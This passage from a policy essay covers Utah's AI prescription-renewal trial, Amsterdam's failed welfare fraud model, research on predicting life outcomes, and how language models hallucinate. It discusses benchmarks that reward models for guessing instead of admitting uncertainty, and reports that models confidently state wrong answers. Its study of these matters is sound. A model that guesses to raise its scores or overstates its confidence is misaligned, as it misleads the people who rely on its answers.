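A patient with high blood pressure may take the same tablets for decades, and someone has to approve each renewal. In January 2026, Utah announced a 12-month trial in which a program made by Doctronic, a health technology company, would take over some of this work. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state rules, but not federal ones, for a company that agrees to conditions.

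The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the program to renewing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only for drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The program may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The permitted drugs treat conditions including diabetes, asthma, migraine, depression and high blood pressure, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits.

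The program gains authority in three phases. In the first, a physician reviews the renewals for the first 250 patients. Later, the program can approve renewals without a physician's sign-off. It checks the patient's identity and any reasons the drug might be unsafe, and it passes uncertain cases to clinicians, according to Medical Economics (2026). This applies the third view's method within the fourth view's limits. Pharmacists can also see which renewals came from AI and send any of them to a Doctronic physician, which adds a check that doesn't depend on the program's confidence.

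Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Choosing a treatment plan is a different task from deciding whether an existing prescription is still safe, so the figure is limited evidence of how well the system does the second. If the same rate applied to those decisions, physicians checking 250 patients would expect to disagree with the program two or three times. This estimate doesn't establish how much 250 checks can prove about rare errors.

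About three months after the launch, the Office reported that the trial was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its program and the clinicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each as none, minor, or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the program had found possible weaknesses, but the Office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits so far, such as patients' appreciation of a service available at any hour and in several languages.

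These results are reassuring but limited. Because a practitioner authorised every renewal, the absence of serious incidents shows only that the program and the practitioner are safe together, whereas the later phases will depend on the program being safe without that authorisation. The disagreements are more informative, but the company whose product was on trial rated them. An independent clinician who did not know which answer came from the program would be a better judge.

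The trial also shows how the scope of a permission can be disputed after it has been given. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which helps the state to license physicians, wrote to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office considered whether the program should have access to the health record kept by a patient's usual doctor. A record could contain something the patient forgot to mention, such as a recent kidney test. The Office also compared the information available to the program with what people in US healthcare normally have when they approve renewals. The comparison is fair because a busy clinic may check very little, but a program that repeats the clinic's omissions could do so for many more patients.

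### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's experience shows what a live trial can reveal after careful preparation. The city wanted a fairer way to decide which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. Dutch officials had good reason to be cautious, because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that brought down the national government in 2021. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the city's attempt.

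The city's model, Smart Check, scored applications using 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and whether they had claimed benefits before. It didn't use nationality, sex or age, and staff could see how much each fact contributed to a score. A high score led to an investigation by a person, not to a refusal. The city consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the whole idea.

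Tests on past cases showed that an early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers gave some training cases more weight and others less, which reduced the gap. In 2023, the city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months.

In live use, the bias reversed, and Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November because the model had failed in both its aims, to be fairer and more effective than the existing process.

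Both sides of the argument can use this case. The welfare recipients' council could say that the city should have listened at the start and spent the money on helping people fill in their forms correctly. Supporters of permission by rule can answer that the city found the fault within three months, while people still made every final decision, and that it was willing to stop, whereas Robodebt ran for about four years. In Amsterdam, the paperwork and the tests on past data had both gone fairly well, and only the trial on new applicants showed that the correction for bias had not held.

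### Objections and replies

Amsterdam spent about half a million euros on a model that it never adopted, and a small town could not afford that. Such fixed costs favour large companies and agencies. The EU has tried to reduce them by giving small firms simpler forms and by letting organisations reuse parts of a privacy assessment when they assess the effect on rights. Supporters can reply that mistakes are expensive too, as the sums in the Robodebt case show. That argument applies only to systems that could do serious damage, so it supports strict rules for high-stakes decisions and light ones for everything else.

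A second worry is that organisations will produce documents without making their systems safer. A practitioner writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeatedly found that organisations using high-risk systems lacked evidence of how they used, monitored and logged them. Some assumed that all this was the vendor's job. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, question whether the Act's assessments are adequate, partly because AI could affect more than the 23 rights they count in the Act. This objection is strong because a form can describe an oversight procedure that nobody follows. The best answer is to require results as well as descriptions. To check that a procedure works in practice, a regulator could ask how many outputs staff overrode last month, how often they were right to, and how many appeals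 succeeded.

Rules can also come too late. European institutions can go on using systems that lawmakers considered risky enough to regulate in 2024, and many of these institutions will have no new duties until December 2027 or later. Utah avoided this delay by writing conditions for one product, but the state's medical board had no chance to question the agreement beforehand.

The most serious objection, from people who hold the first view, is that a good tool helps nobody while regulators decide whether to allow it. Utah's announcement, reprinted by Utah Policy, described patients' failure to take their medication as one of the largest causes of preventable harm, and quicker renewals could prevent some of it. Regulators tend to get the blame for harm from a tool they allowed, but rarely for harm that a forbidden tool would have prevented.

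Staged permission is meant to reduce this loss. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a new tool would prevent 10 serious harms a month if everyone used it, and a 20% chance that it would cause 20. Suppose too that three months of use are enough to find out which is true. The table compares the results over a year.

| Course of action | If the tool is good | If the tool is bad | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
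| Refuse permission | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let everyone use it, and stop after three months if it is bad | 120 harms prevented | 60 harms caused | 84 prevented |
| Let 5% use it for three months, then everyone if it is good | 91.5 harms prevented | 3 harms caused | 72.6 prevented |

The staged trial gives up about a seventh of the expected benefit but reduces the worst outcome from 60 harms to three. Someone who counts every harm equally should let everyone use the tool from the start. But anyone who thinks it worse for the state to cause an injury than to fail to prevent one, or who doubts the 80% estimate, has good reason to begin with the trial. Refusing the tool altogether is the worst choice on these figures, though it would be the best if the tool were likely enough to be bad.

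The example may make staging look better than it is, because a trial with a twentieth of the patients produces a twentieth of the evidence and may need longer than three months. Each extra month would mean about eight more harms that the tool could have been expected to prevent. A regulator who takes the objection seriously would therefore decide before the trial what result would justify the next phase and by what date, and would have to give reasons for any delay after the tool had passed.

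## Can life outcomes be predicted for individuals?

A regulator can set a sensible target for a risk score only if it knows how well anyone could predict the outcome. One of Wang and colleagues' objections to basing decisions on predictions is that social outcomes are unpredictable. Those who favor using AI wherever it outperforms people can reply that predictions improve as data and methods improve.

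Who is right depends partly on how much of the error is irreducible rather than learning error. If nothing on record at the time of a hearing distinguishes the defendants who will reoffend from those who won't, a court that relies on a risk score will keep jailing people who would not have reoffended, however good the tool becomes. A judge with the same record faces the same limit, so unpredictability doesn't favor judges over formulas, but it does give a reason to ask whether the decision should depend on a prediction at all.

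### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, originally called the Fragile Families study, follows thousands of children born in large US cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Its researchers interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, gave the children tests and visited their homes. In 2017, before outside researchers could see the data from age 15, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues held a competition, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

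The 160 teams received 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age 9. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from age 15: the child's grades and grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. The teams then had to predict these outcomes for families whose results they had not seen.

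The organisers scored the predictions with R². Let *y* be a family's true outcome, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average outcome in the training data. Then

R² = 1 − [sum of (*y* − *ŷ*)²] / [sum of (*y* − *ȳ*)²].

Perfect predictions score 1. Giving every family the average scores 0, and anything less accurate than that has a negative score.

The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if one guessed the average for everybody. With an R² of 0.05, it is less than 3% smaller.

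Salganik and colleagues also tested a simple model with four predictors chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or a closely related measure, at age 9. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. Although the teams used a wide variety of methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. This makes it unlikely that they all failed because they lacked a better algorithm, but it doesn't show how well they could have predicted with different data.

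### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why life outcomes were hard to predict (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below what the Challenge's best model had predicted. The person leading each interview knew neither the child's grades nor the prediction.

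To organise what they heard, they split prediction error in two. Let *X* be a child's record up to age 9, *Y* the child's grades at 15 and *f(X)* the prediction. Writing E for an average, the expected squared error is

E[(*Y* − *f(X)*)²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f(X)* − E[*Y* | *X*])²].

The first term on the right is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among children with identical records. The second is learning error, the squared difference between the prediction and the true average for those children. Suppose ten children have identical records, and at age 15, half have a grade average of 2.0 and half have 3.0. The best possible prediction for all ten is 2.5, which still has a mean squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 2.8 adds a learning error of 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.34.

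A girl whom Lundberg and colleagues call Bella had a settled childhood, but by 15 she was fighting at school and struggling in class. Her father had died unexpectedly and her mother had become depressed, both after the last survey the model could use. No question asked at age 9 could have revealed this. Prediction errors can also have trivial causes. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term studying in the basement, where he played video games. The survey happened to record his grades for that term, and his average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother banned him from the basement and his grades recovered.

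Other errors were irreducible with the data collected, but better survey questions might have reduced them. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. The survey did not record this help. Hennessey's mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, which put her in the same category as children with much milder difficulties.

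But adding questions can increase learning error. One child was mentored by a wealthy family from another state, and another child's landlord built a gym in the basement for him. A survey could ask about such experiences, but presumably few families would report anything similar, so a model would have little data for learning how such experiences affect grades. Even if each of the 12,942 facts had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the people who have ever lived. Adding families reduces learning error but not irreducible error.

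Forty interviews can show that these causes exist, but not how much of the total error each one accounts for. Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be common, except probably when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value, or when the forecast covers a very short period, such as a day. The sepsis alarm comes close to the second exception, unlike a forecast of whether a child will later suffer maltreatment.

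### Millions of models

The six outcomes in the Challenge might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri et al., 2026) tested this by using the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including health, schooling, family income and friendships. The study trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, combining 17 types of model with different ways of preparing the data and choosing the facts to use. It selected the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another, so that a model could not get a good score by luck.

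The winners' median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winner did no better than guessing the average. Cantrell and colleagues also measured "skill", a weather forecasting term that here means the gain in R² over a model that uses only one fact. The median gain was 0.01. The table shows some of the more predictable outcomes.

| Outcome at age 15 | R², winning model | R², one-fact model |
|---|---|---|
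| Caregiver is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Child has an asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Household received food stamps in the past year | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The complex models predicted height better than the one-fact model, which used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's relative height at age 9, the two-fact model matched the complex models' score of 0.62.

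On the five outcomes that both studies covered, these models did about as well as the winners of the Challenge, so the low scores are probably not due to careless modelling. However, Cantrell and colleagues used a small sample of 2,121 families, keeping the other half of the data to check their results after peer review. They also predicted six years ahead, whereas welfare agencies often need forecasts only weeks or months ahead, which are likely to be more accurate. But all the children belonged to one cohort, so the models were not tested on changes over time, which an agency's models would have to handle.

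### Births in the Netherlands

Dutch government registers avoid the problem of small samples because they cover the whole population. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They used data up to 2020 on people aged 18 to 45 at the time. Some used a detailed survey, in which the outcome was known for 1,382 people. Others used registers of income, education, housing, family ties and employment for nearly 6 million.

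The organisers scored the entries with F1, which combines precision (of the people predicted to have a child, the share who did) with recall (of the people who had a child, the share the model identified). F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 91% | 55% |
| Recall | 66% | 64% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
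| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 of a model using only stated intentions to have children | 0.64 | not available |

The two best scores are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. After Sivak and colleagues matched the birth rates, the survey model scored 0.63, so it did at least as well as a model trained on 4 million people. The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have children. Only 38% of the survey entries beat a model that used only those answers. Courts have no equivalent question to ask, because a defendant who plans to miss his trial has a strong incentive to deny it.

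The best models had about three times the F1 of the demographic model, which used age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. This gain over a simple model is much larger than in the US studies, but the comparison may overstate it. Several teams adjusted their cut-off between "yes" and "no" to maximise F1, while the demographic model used a fixed cut-off of 50%.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how accurately anyone could predict who will have a child. They simulated people whose chances of having a child depended only on age, partnership and intentions, and then added biological luck. Some couples conceive in the first month of trying and others in the third year, some pregnancies end in miscarriage, and contraception sometimes fails. A model given everything except the luck had an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 on data like the survey's, depending on how many births one attributes to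 failed contraception. Luck in conception and pregnancy therefore explains only part of the errors. The rest must come from missing information, imperfect methods or other kinds of luck, such as whether someone meets a partner.

Training on more people would probably not help much, because the register model hardly improved once it had about 100,000 training cases. More information about each person might help, since adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among the people for whom both were available.

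### Transformers trained on life histories

The best-known evidence for greater predictability comes from *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on Danish employment and hospital records from 2008 to 2015. They turned each event, such as a month's pay or a diagnosis, into a short "sentence" of codes. The network, life2vec, first learned to fill in missing codes and to recognise when events were out of order. The researchers then trained it to predict which people aged 55 or younger would die within the next four years.

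Life2vec scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares yes-or-no predictions with outcomes. Guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Savcisens and colleagues report that this was 11% better than the methods they compared it with, which included actuarial tables and other neural networks. They also looked at five people who died after life2vec had rated them as very likely to survive. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack. Savcisens and colleagues describe life2vec as a research prototype that nobody should yet use for real decisions.

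A language model trained on survey histories has also outperformed other models, though it was still wrong in most cases. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that the model correctly predicted both a person's next life event and their age when it happened 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best model. When the next event was death, it was right 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the best alternative.

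In the Dutch competition, teams tried both approaches on the registers. An adapted version of life2vec and an adapted language model each had an F1 of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of an older method based on decision trees. Savcisens is one of the study's many coauthors, so the test was unlikely to be biased against life2vec. However, it concerned births, and the organisers had left out medical treatment records, which might matter more for predicting deaths. Cantrell and colleagues did not test these newer methods either. They also mention a transformer that Shmatko and others trained on disease histories in 2025, and say that such methods have yet to be tested at scale.

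### Why a good ranking can be a poor forecast

Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 will die within four years, and a model flags 1,000 people as likely to die. If 416 of them do, the model has a Matthews coefficient of 0.41, and a person it flags is about 70 times as likely to die as one it doesn't. But 584 of the people it flags survive, and it misses 584 deaths. A model can rank people well just by giving higher scores to groups in which the outcome is more common, but forecasting well for one person requires finding groups in which nearly everyone, or nearly no one, has the outcome.

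The Dutch register model shows the same difference with real data. Its published rates imply that 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did so, compared with about 6.5% of the others. Its predictions were correct for about 87% of people overall, while predicting that nobody would have a child would have been correct for about 85%.

A low R² can also hide useful differences in risk. If half of a population has a 10% risk and the other half a 30% risk, a model that assigns everyone the correct risk has an R² of only 0.06. An agency with spare places in a harmless support programme would still have good reason to offer them to the higher-risk half first. The German unemployment model did much better than a lottery despite its low R².

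The predictability a decision needs therefore depends on its threshold. If a court thinks that jailing a harmless person is four times as bad as releasing someone who commits a serious crime, it should detain someone only if their probability of committing one is above 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%. Nobody in this imaginary population has a predicted risk near that threshold, so the model gives the court no reason to detain anyone. Low predictability is a much stronger objection to using scores for detention than to using them to offer help.

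### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate but wrong about different people. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity. They measure it in two ways, both of which compare the most accurate model of a given type with every other model of that type whose error rate is at most *ε* higher. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one of these other models. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if an institution switched from the most accurate model to one of the others.

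They applied this to ProPublica's records of defendants assessed with COMPAS, training their own simple models to predict rearrest. The best model was wrong about a third of the time. They then considered other models with error rates up to one percentage point higher. Switching to one of these could change the prediction for up to 17% of the defendants, and 44% would get a different prediction from at least one of them. Across eight sets of criminal justice data, this second share, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53%.

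Multiplicity is limited when predictions are accurate. Two models can give different yes-or-no answers about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people on whom they disagree (the discrepancy) can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model's error rate is *R* and the other's is at most *ε* higher, the discrepancy is at most 2*R* + *ε*. With *R* at 2% and *ε* at 1%, no more than 5% of answers could change. With *R* at 33% and the same *ε*, the limit is 67%, so many people's answers could depend on which model the developer chooses.

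That choice affects some groups more than others. In the data on rearrest for violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white defendants. Research on lifespans shows a similar pattern. *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, an article in the online population research magazine N-IUSSP, reports that models explained less of the variation among Black Americans and among men with low incomes or little education.

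The 44% is a worst case, because for each person Marx and colleagues searched for a competing model that would change that person's answer. When they compared only models that a developer might produce with ordinary software, ambiguity fell to 10%. Models can also give different risk estimates without changing any yes-or-no answer. In an artificial example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models gave the same answer about everyone, but one estimated a particular case's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A hospital that treats patients whose risk is above 10% would treat this patient only if it used the second model.

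An institution could average many good models so that the result depends less on one developer's choices. Averaging doesn't make the outcome itself more certain, and in both the Challenge and the Dutch competition, combining entries improved accuracy little or not at all. Supporters of prediction can fairly point out that judges disagree too, and that a defendant's liberty may depend on which judge is on duty. With models, though, an institution can measure the disagreement before it decides anything. Marx and colleagues suggest reporting this disagreement alongside the error rate. They also suggest considering whether to give the more favourable answer to people on whom good models conflict, or not to use the models at all.

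### What would change either side's mind

Lundberg and colleagues think the strongest evidence would come from predictions that researchers register before the outcomes occur, or from competitions like the Challenge. A sceptic about bail scores should reconsider if, in such a test on a court's own records from a later year, a model identified a group whose rate of serious crime exceeded the court's threshold for detention. The model would also have to beat a simple rule clearly, other good models would have to pick mostly the same people, and the researchers would have to allow for selective labels, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in the bail study.

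The view that better data will solve the problem would be in doubt if models trained on whole populations, with health records and good survey questions added, still predicted little better than models using a few well-chosen facts. The Dutch study already counts against the idea that more cases will be enough, but combining two data sources improved its predictions, so better information may still help. These results matter less to the narrower claim that algorithms predict better than judges. That claim would be wrong if judges, working with real defendants and all the information available in court, made no more serious errors than the algorithm.

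## Do language models know when they are wrong?

A court can compare risk scores with what defendants later did. Language models are harder to judge this way because they usually give no score, and any percentage in a reply is generated text, like the rest of the reply. A hospital or law firm that wants a model to act when confident and refer other cases to a person needs a signal that tracks whether the model's answers are right. In this debate, saying that a model "knows" it is wrong means only that such a signal exists.

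A sign that a language model's answer is wrong could come from the probabilities it gives to different answers, from the confidence it states in words, or from its declining to answer. These signs don't always agree. When asked for a date, a model can give a low probability to each of hundreds of dates and still state one of them as fact.

### Why learning from text produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about base models, which have learned to imitate a huge body of text but have had no further training. The theorem is based on the idea that producing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether text is valid.

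Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Let err be the chance that the base model's output is an error. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, appearing as often as they do in the kind of text the model learned from, and half are errors picked at random. The base model can take this test without further training. It counts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise counts it as an error. Let err_iiv be the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

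err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The first correction term, |*V*|/|*E*|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, *δ*, measures a kind of miscalibration. The model gives some texts a probability above the cutoff, and *δ* is the difference between how often it produces texts from this group and how often they occur in the text it imitates.

Suppose the model accepts 10% of the errors in the test and rejects 30% of the valid texts. Each accepted error must have a probability above the cutoff of 1/|*E*|, so together they make up more than 10% of the model's output. The model must also produce texts from below the cutoff 30% of the time, to within *δ*. Valid texts below the cutoff make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest of the output below the cutoff must be errors. The model's output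 therefore contains about 40% errors, but it gets 20% of the test wrong, because errors and valid texts each make up half of the test.

Ordinary training tends to keep *δ* small. It penalises a model for giving low probability to real text, and whenever *δ* is above zero, scaling up or down the probabilities above the cutoff would reduce the penalty.

Birthdays illustrate the theorem. Each person's birthday is one of 365 possible dates, and no pattern connects it to the person's name. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, so models seldom get it wrong. A less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all, so models are more likely to get it wrong.

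Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be asked about a birthday it has never encountered, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

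The word "about" matters here. If *s* is the share of facts that appear once and *N* is the number of training examples, the full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

When *s* is 20% and *δ* is zero, the minimum error rate is 18% with 100 million examples but only about 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to roughly *s*, so for large amounts of text the bound is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

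### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that language models will always hallucinate, though headlines sometimes say they will. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It has a large *δ* because it doesn't imitate ordinary text, but a hospital's system doesn't need to do that.

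Several studies have found that letting a system look things up reduces hallucinations. But if a search finds nothing useful, a model that has learned to guess may still do so.

Some errors also have causes other than missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Language models process words in chunks rather than letters, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained on step-by-step reasoning, spells out the word and reliably counts one D. In the terms used earlier, DeepSeek-V3's mistake was learning error, which a better method removed.

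Birthdays are also an extreme case, because they follow no pattern. Thousands of texts discuss how to treat heart failure, and they agree on much of it. The theorem is more worrying for questions about the dose of a drug for a very rare disease or what a minor court decided in 1987, because the answer may appear in the training text once or not at all.

A base model's probabilities may be reasonable even when the answer is unknown. If it gives every date for an unknown birthday a chance of about 1 in 365, those probabilities correctly represent the uncertainty. But when software picks one date and prints it, the reader sees only that date, not its low probability.

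### Why later training doesn't stop the guessing

Developers give a base model further training partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests works against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

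OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini ranks first by number of right answers, although it made almost three times as many errors as the newer model. The newer model is still not very good at declining to answer when it would be wrong. For every 100 questions, it answered 48 and got 26 of those wrong.

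Kalai and colleagues propose to put a confidence target *t* in the instructions to each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.9, an error costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. At 95%, it would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. This is Chow's rule for handing over a case, turned into a marking scheme.

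Stating the confidence target matters as much as the penalty for wrong answers. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a cautious model and a bold one each suit a different marking scheme, and neither is better in general. When a test states the target, the same model can answer freely at 0.5 and hold back at 0.9. An auditor can check whether it does by changing the target and counting the errors.

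The proposal does not settle what the target should be. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally reflect the harm an error causes, but they think this is impractical for general tests because the harm depends on how the model is used. A hospital would have to choose its own target, for the reasons Rudner gave about inductive risk.

Right-or-wrong scoring certainly rewards guessing. It is less clear how much of today's hallucination this explains, because Kalai and colleagues argue from the incentives and don't train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which has an interest in tests that favour its more cautious model. Still, if their explanation is right, models should abstain more once developers compete on tests that punish errors, and there is now some evidence on that.

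### How well confidence tracks accuracy

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also estimate fairly well whether an answer they had just proposed was true. Models trained to predict whether they would know an answer were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

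Later training can damage a language model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match its accuracy. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the base model was well calibrated. It was less so after reinforcement learning, which favours answers that score well. A hospital that uses the finished product therefore can't rely on evidence about the base model's calibration.

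Models were also poor at abstaining, or declining to answer. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including many with no good answer because they omit a necessary fact or assume something false. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Further training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training is supposed to help most.

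The latest figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including health and law. The main score runs from −100 to 100. It rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and does not penalize abstaining, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

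When Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of only 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores.

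Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model that always guesses when it doesn't know has a rate of 100%. In April 2026, the lowest rate listed was 17%. By November, the lowest was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model with a low hallucination rate can also give fewer correct answers. Argon was not among the top three on the main score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (68%) but had a much higher hallucination rate. If the main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the published figures imply roughly the following results for two of the leaders. The lower rows show how they would compare under different penalties for wrong answers.

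| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 586 |
| Wrong | 220 | 46 |
| Partial answer or none | 100 | 368 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 680 | 586 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 460 | 540 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −1,300 | 172 |

Fable got the most questions right, but by this estimate it answered about two thirds of the rest wrongly instead of abstaining. Someone who will check every answer anyway may prefer Fable because it gives more answers, but Carbon is the better choice for someone who will act on the answers without checking them. The last row is a somewhat unfair test of Fable, because nobody told it that an error would lose nine points. It might have abstained more often with that information.

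These results suggest that learning when to abstain is partly separate from learning more facts. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline, while a model that has learned some must determine whether it has learned enough to answer.

The improvement also shows that the weakness found in 2025 was not permanent, at least for questions of fact. AA-Omniscience mostly tests whether a model can detect that it lacks a fact. But a doctor's question can leave out the patient's pregnancy or assume a mistaken diagnosis, and a model that declines obscure questions may still answer it too readily.

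### Confidence over many steps

A confidence threshold that looks strict for one answer can be too low for an agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching for documents, reading them and drafting a letter. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of getting all 20 right, it would need about a 99.7% chance of being right at each step.

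In practice, an agent's steps depend on one another. Some agents notice an early mistake and correct it. Others treat a false statement from step 3 as a fact in step 4, and the later steps may then be consistent with one another but all wrong. An agent's confidence in its last step is therefore a poor guide to the result, and developers need to compare its confidence in the finished work with how often that work is right.

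Some tests of agents now penalize hallucinations. Artificial Analysis runs one based on 120 legal tasks from the company Harvey, in which three judges grade each document an agent produces. A document that meets every listed criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This rule makes sense for legal work because one invented precedent can discredit the rest of a brief.

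### Comparing repeated answers

Users who can't see or don't trust a model's probabilities can ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement was a sign that the answers were unreliable, which someone who asked only once would have missed.

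Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The simplest version works as follows.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, letting the software pick words at random according to their probabilities.
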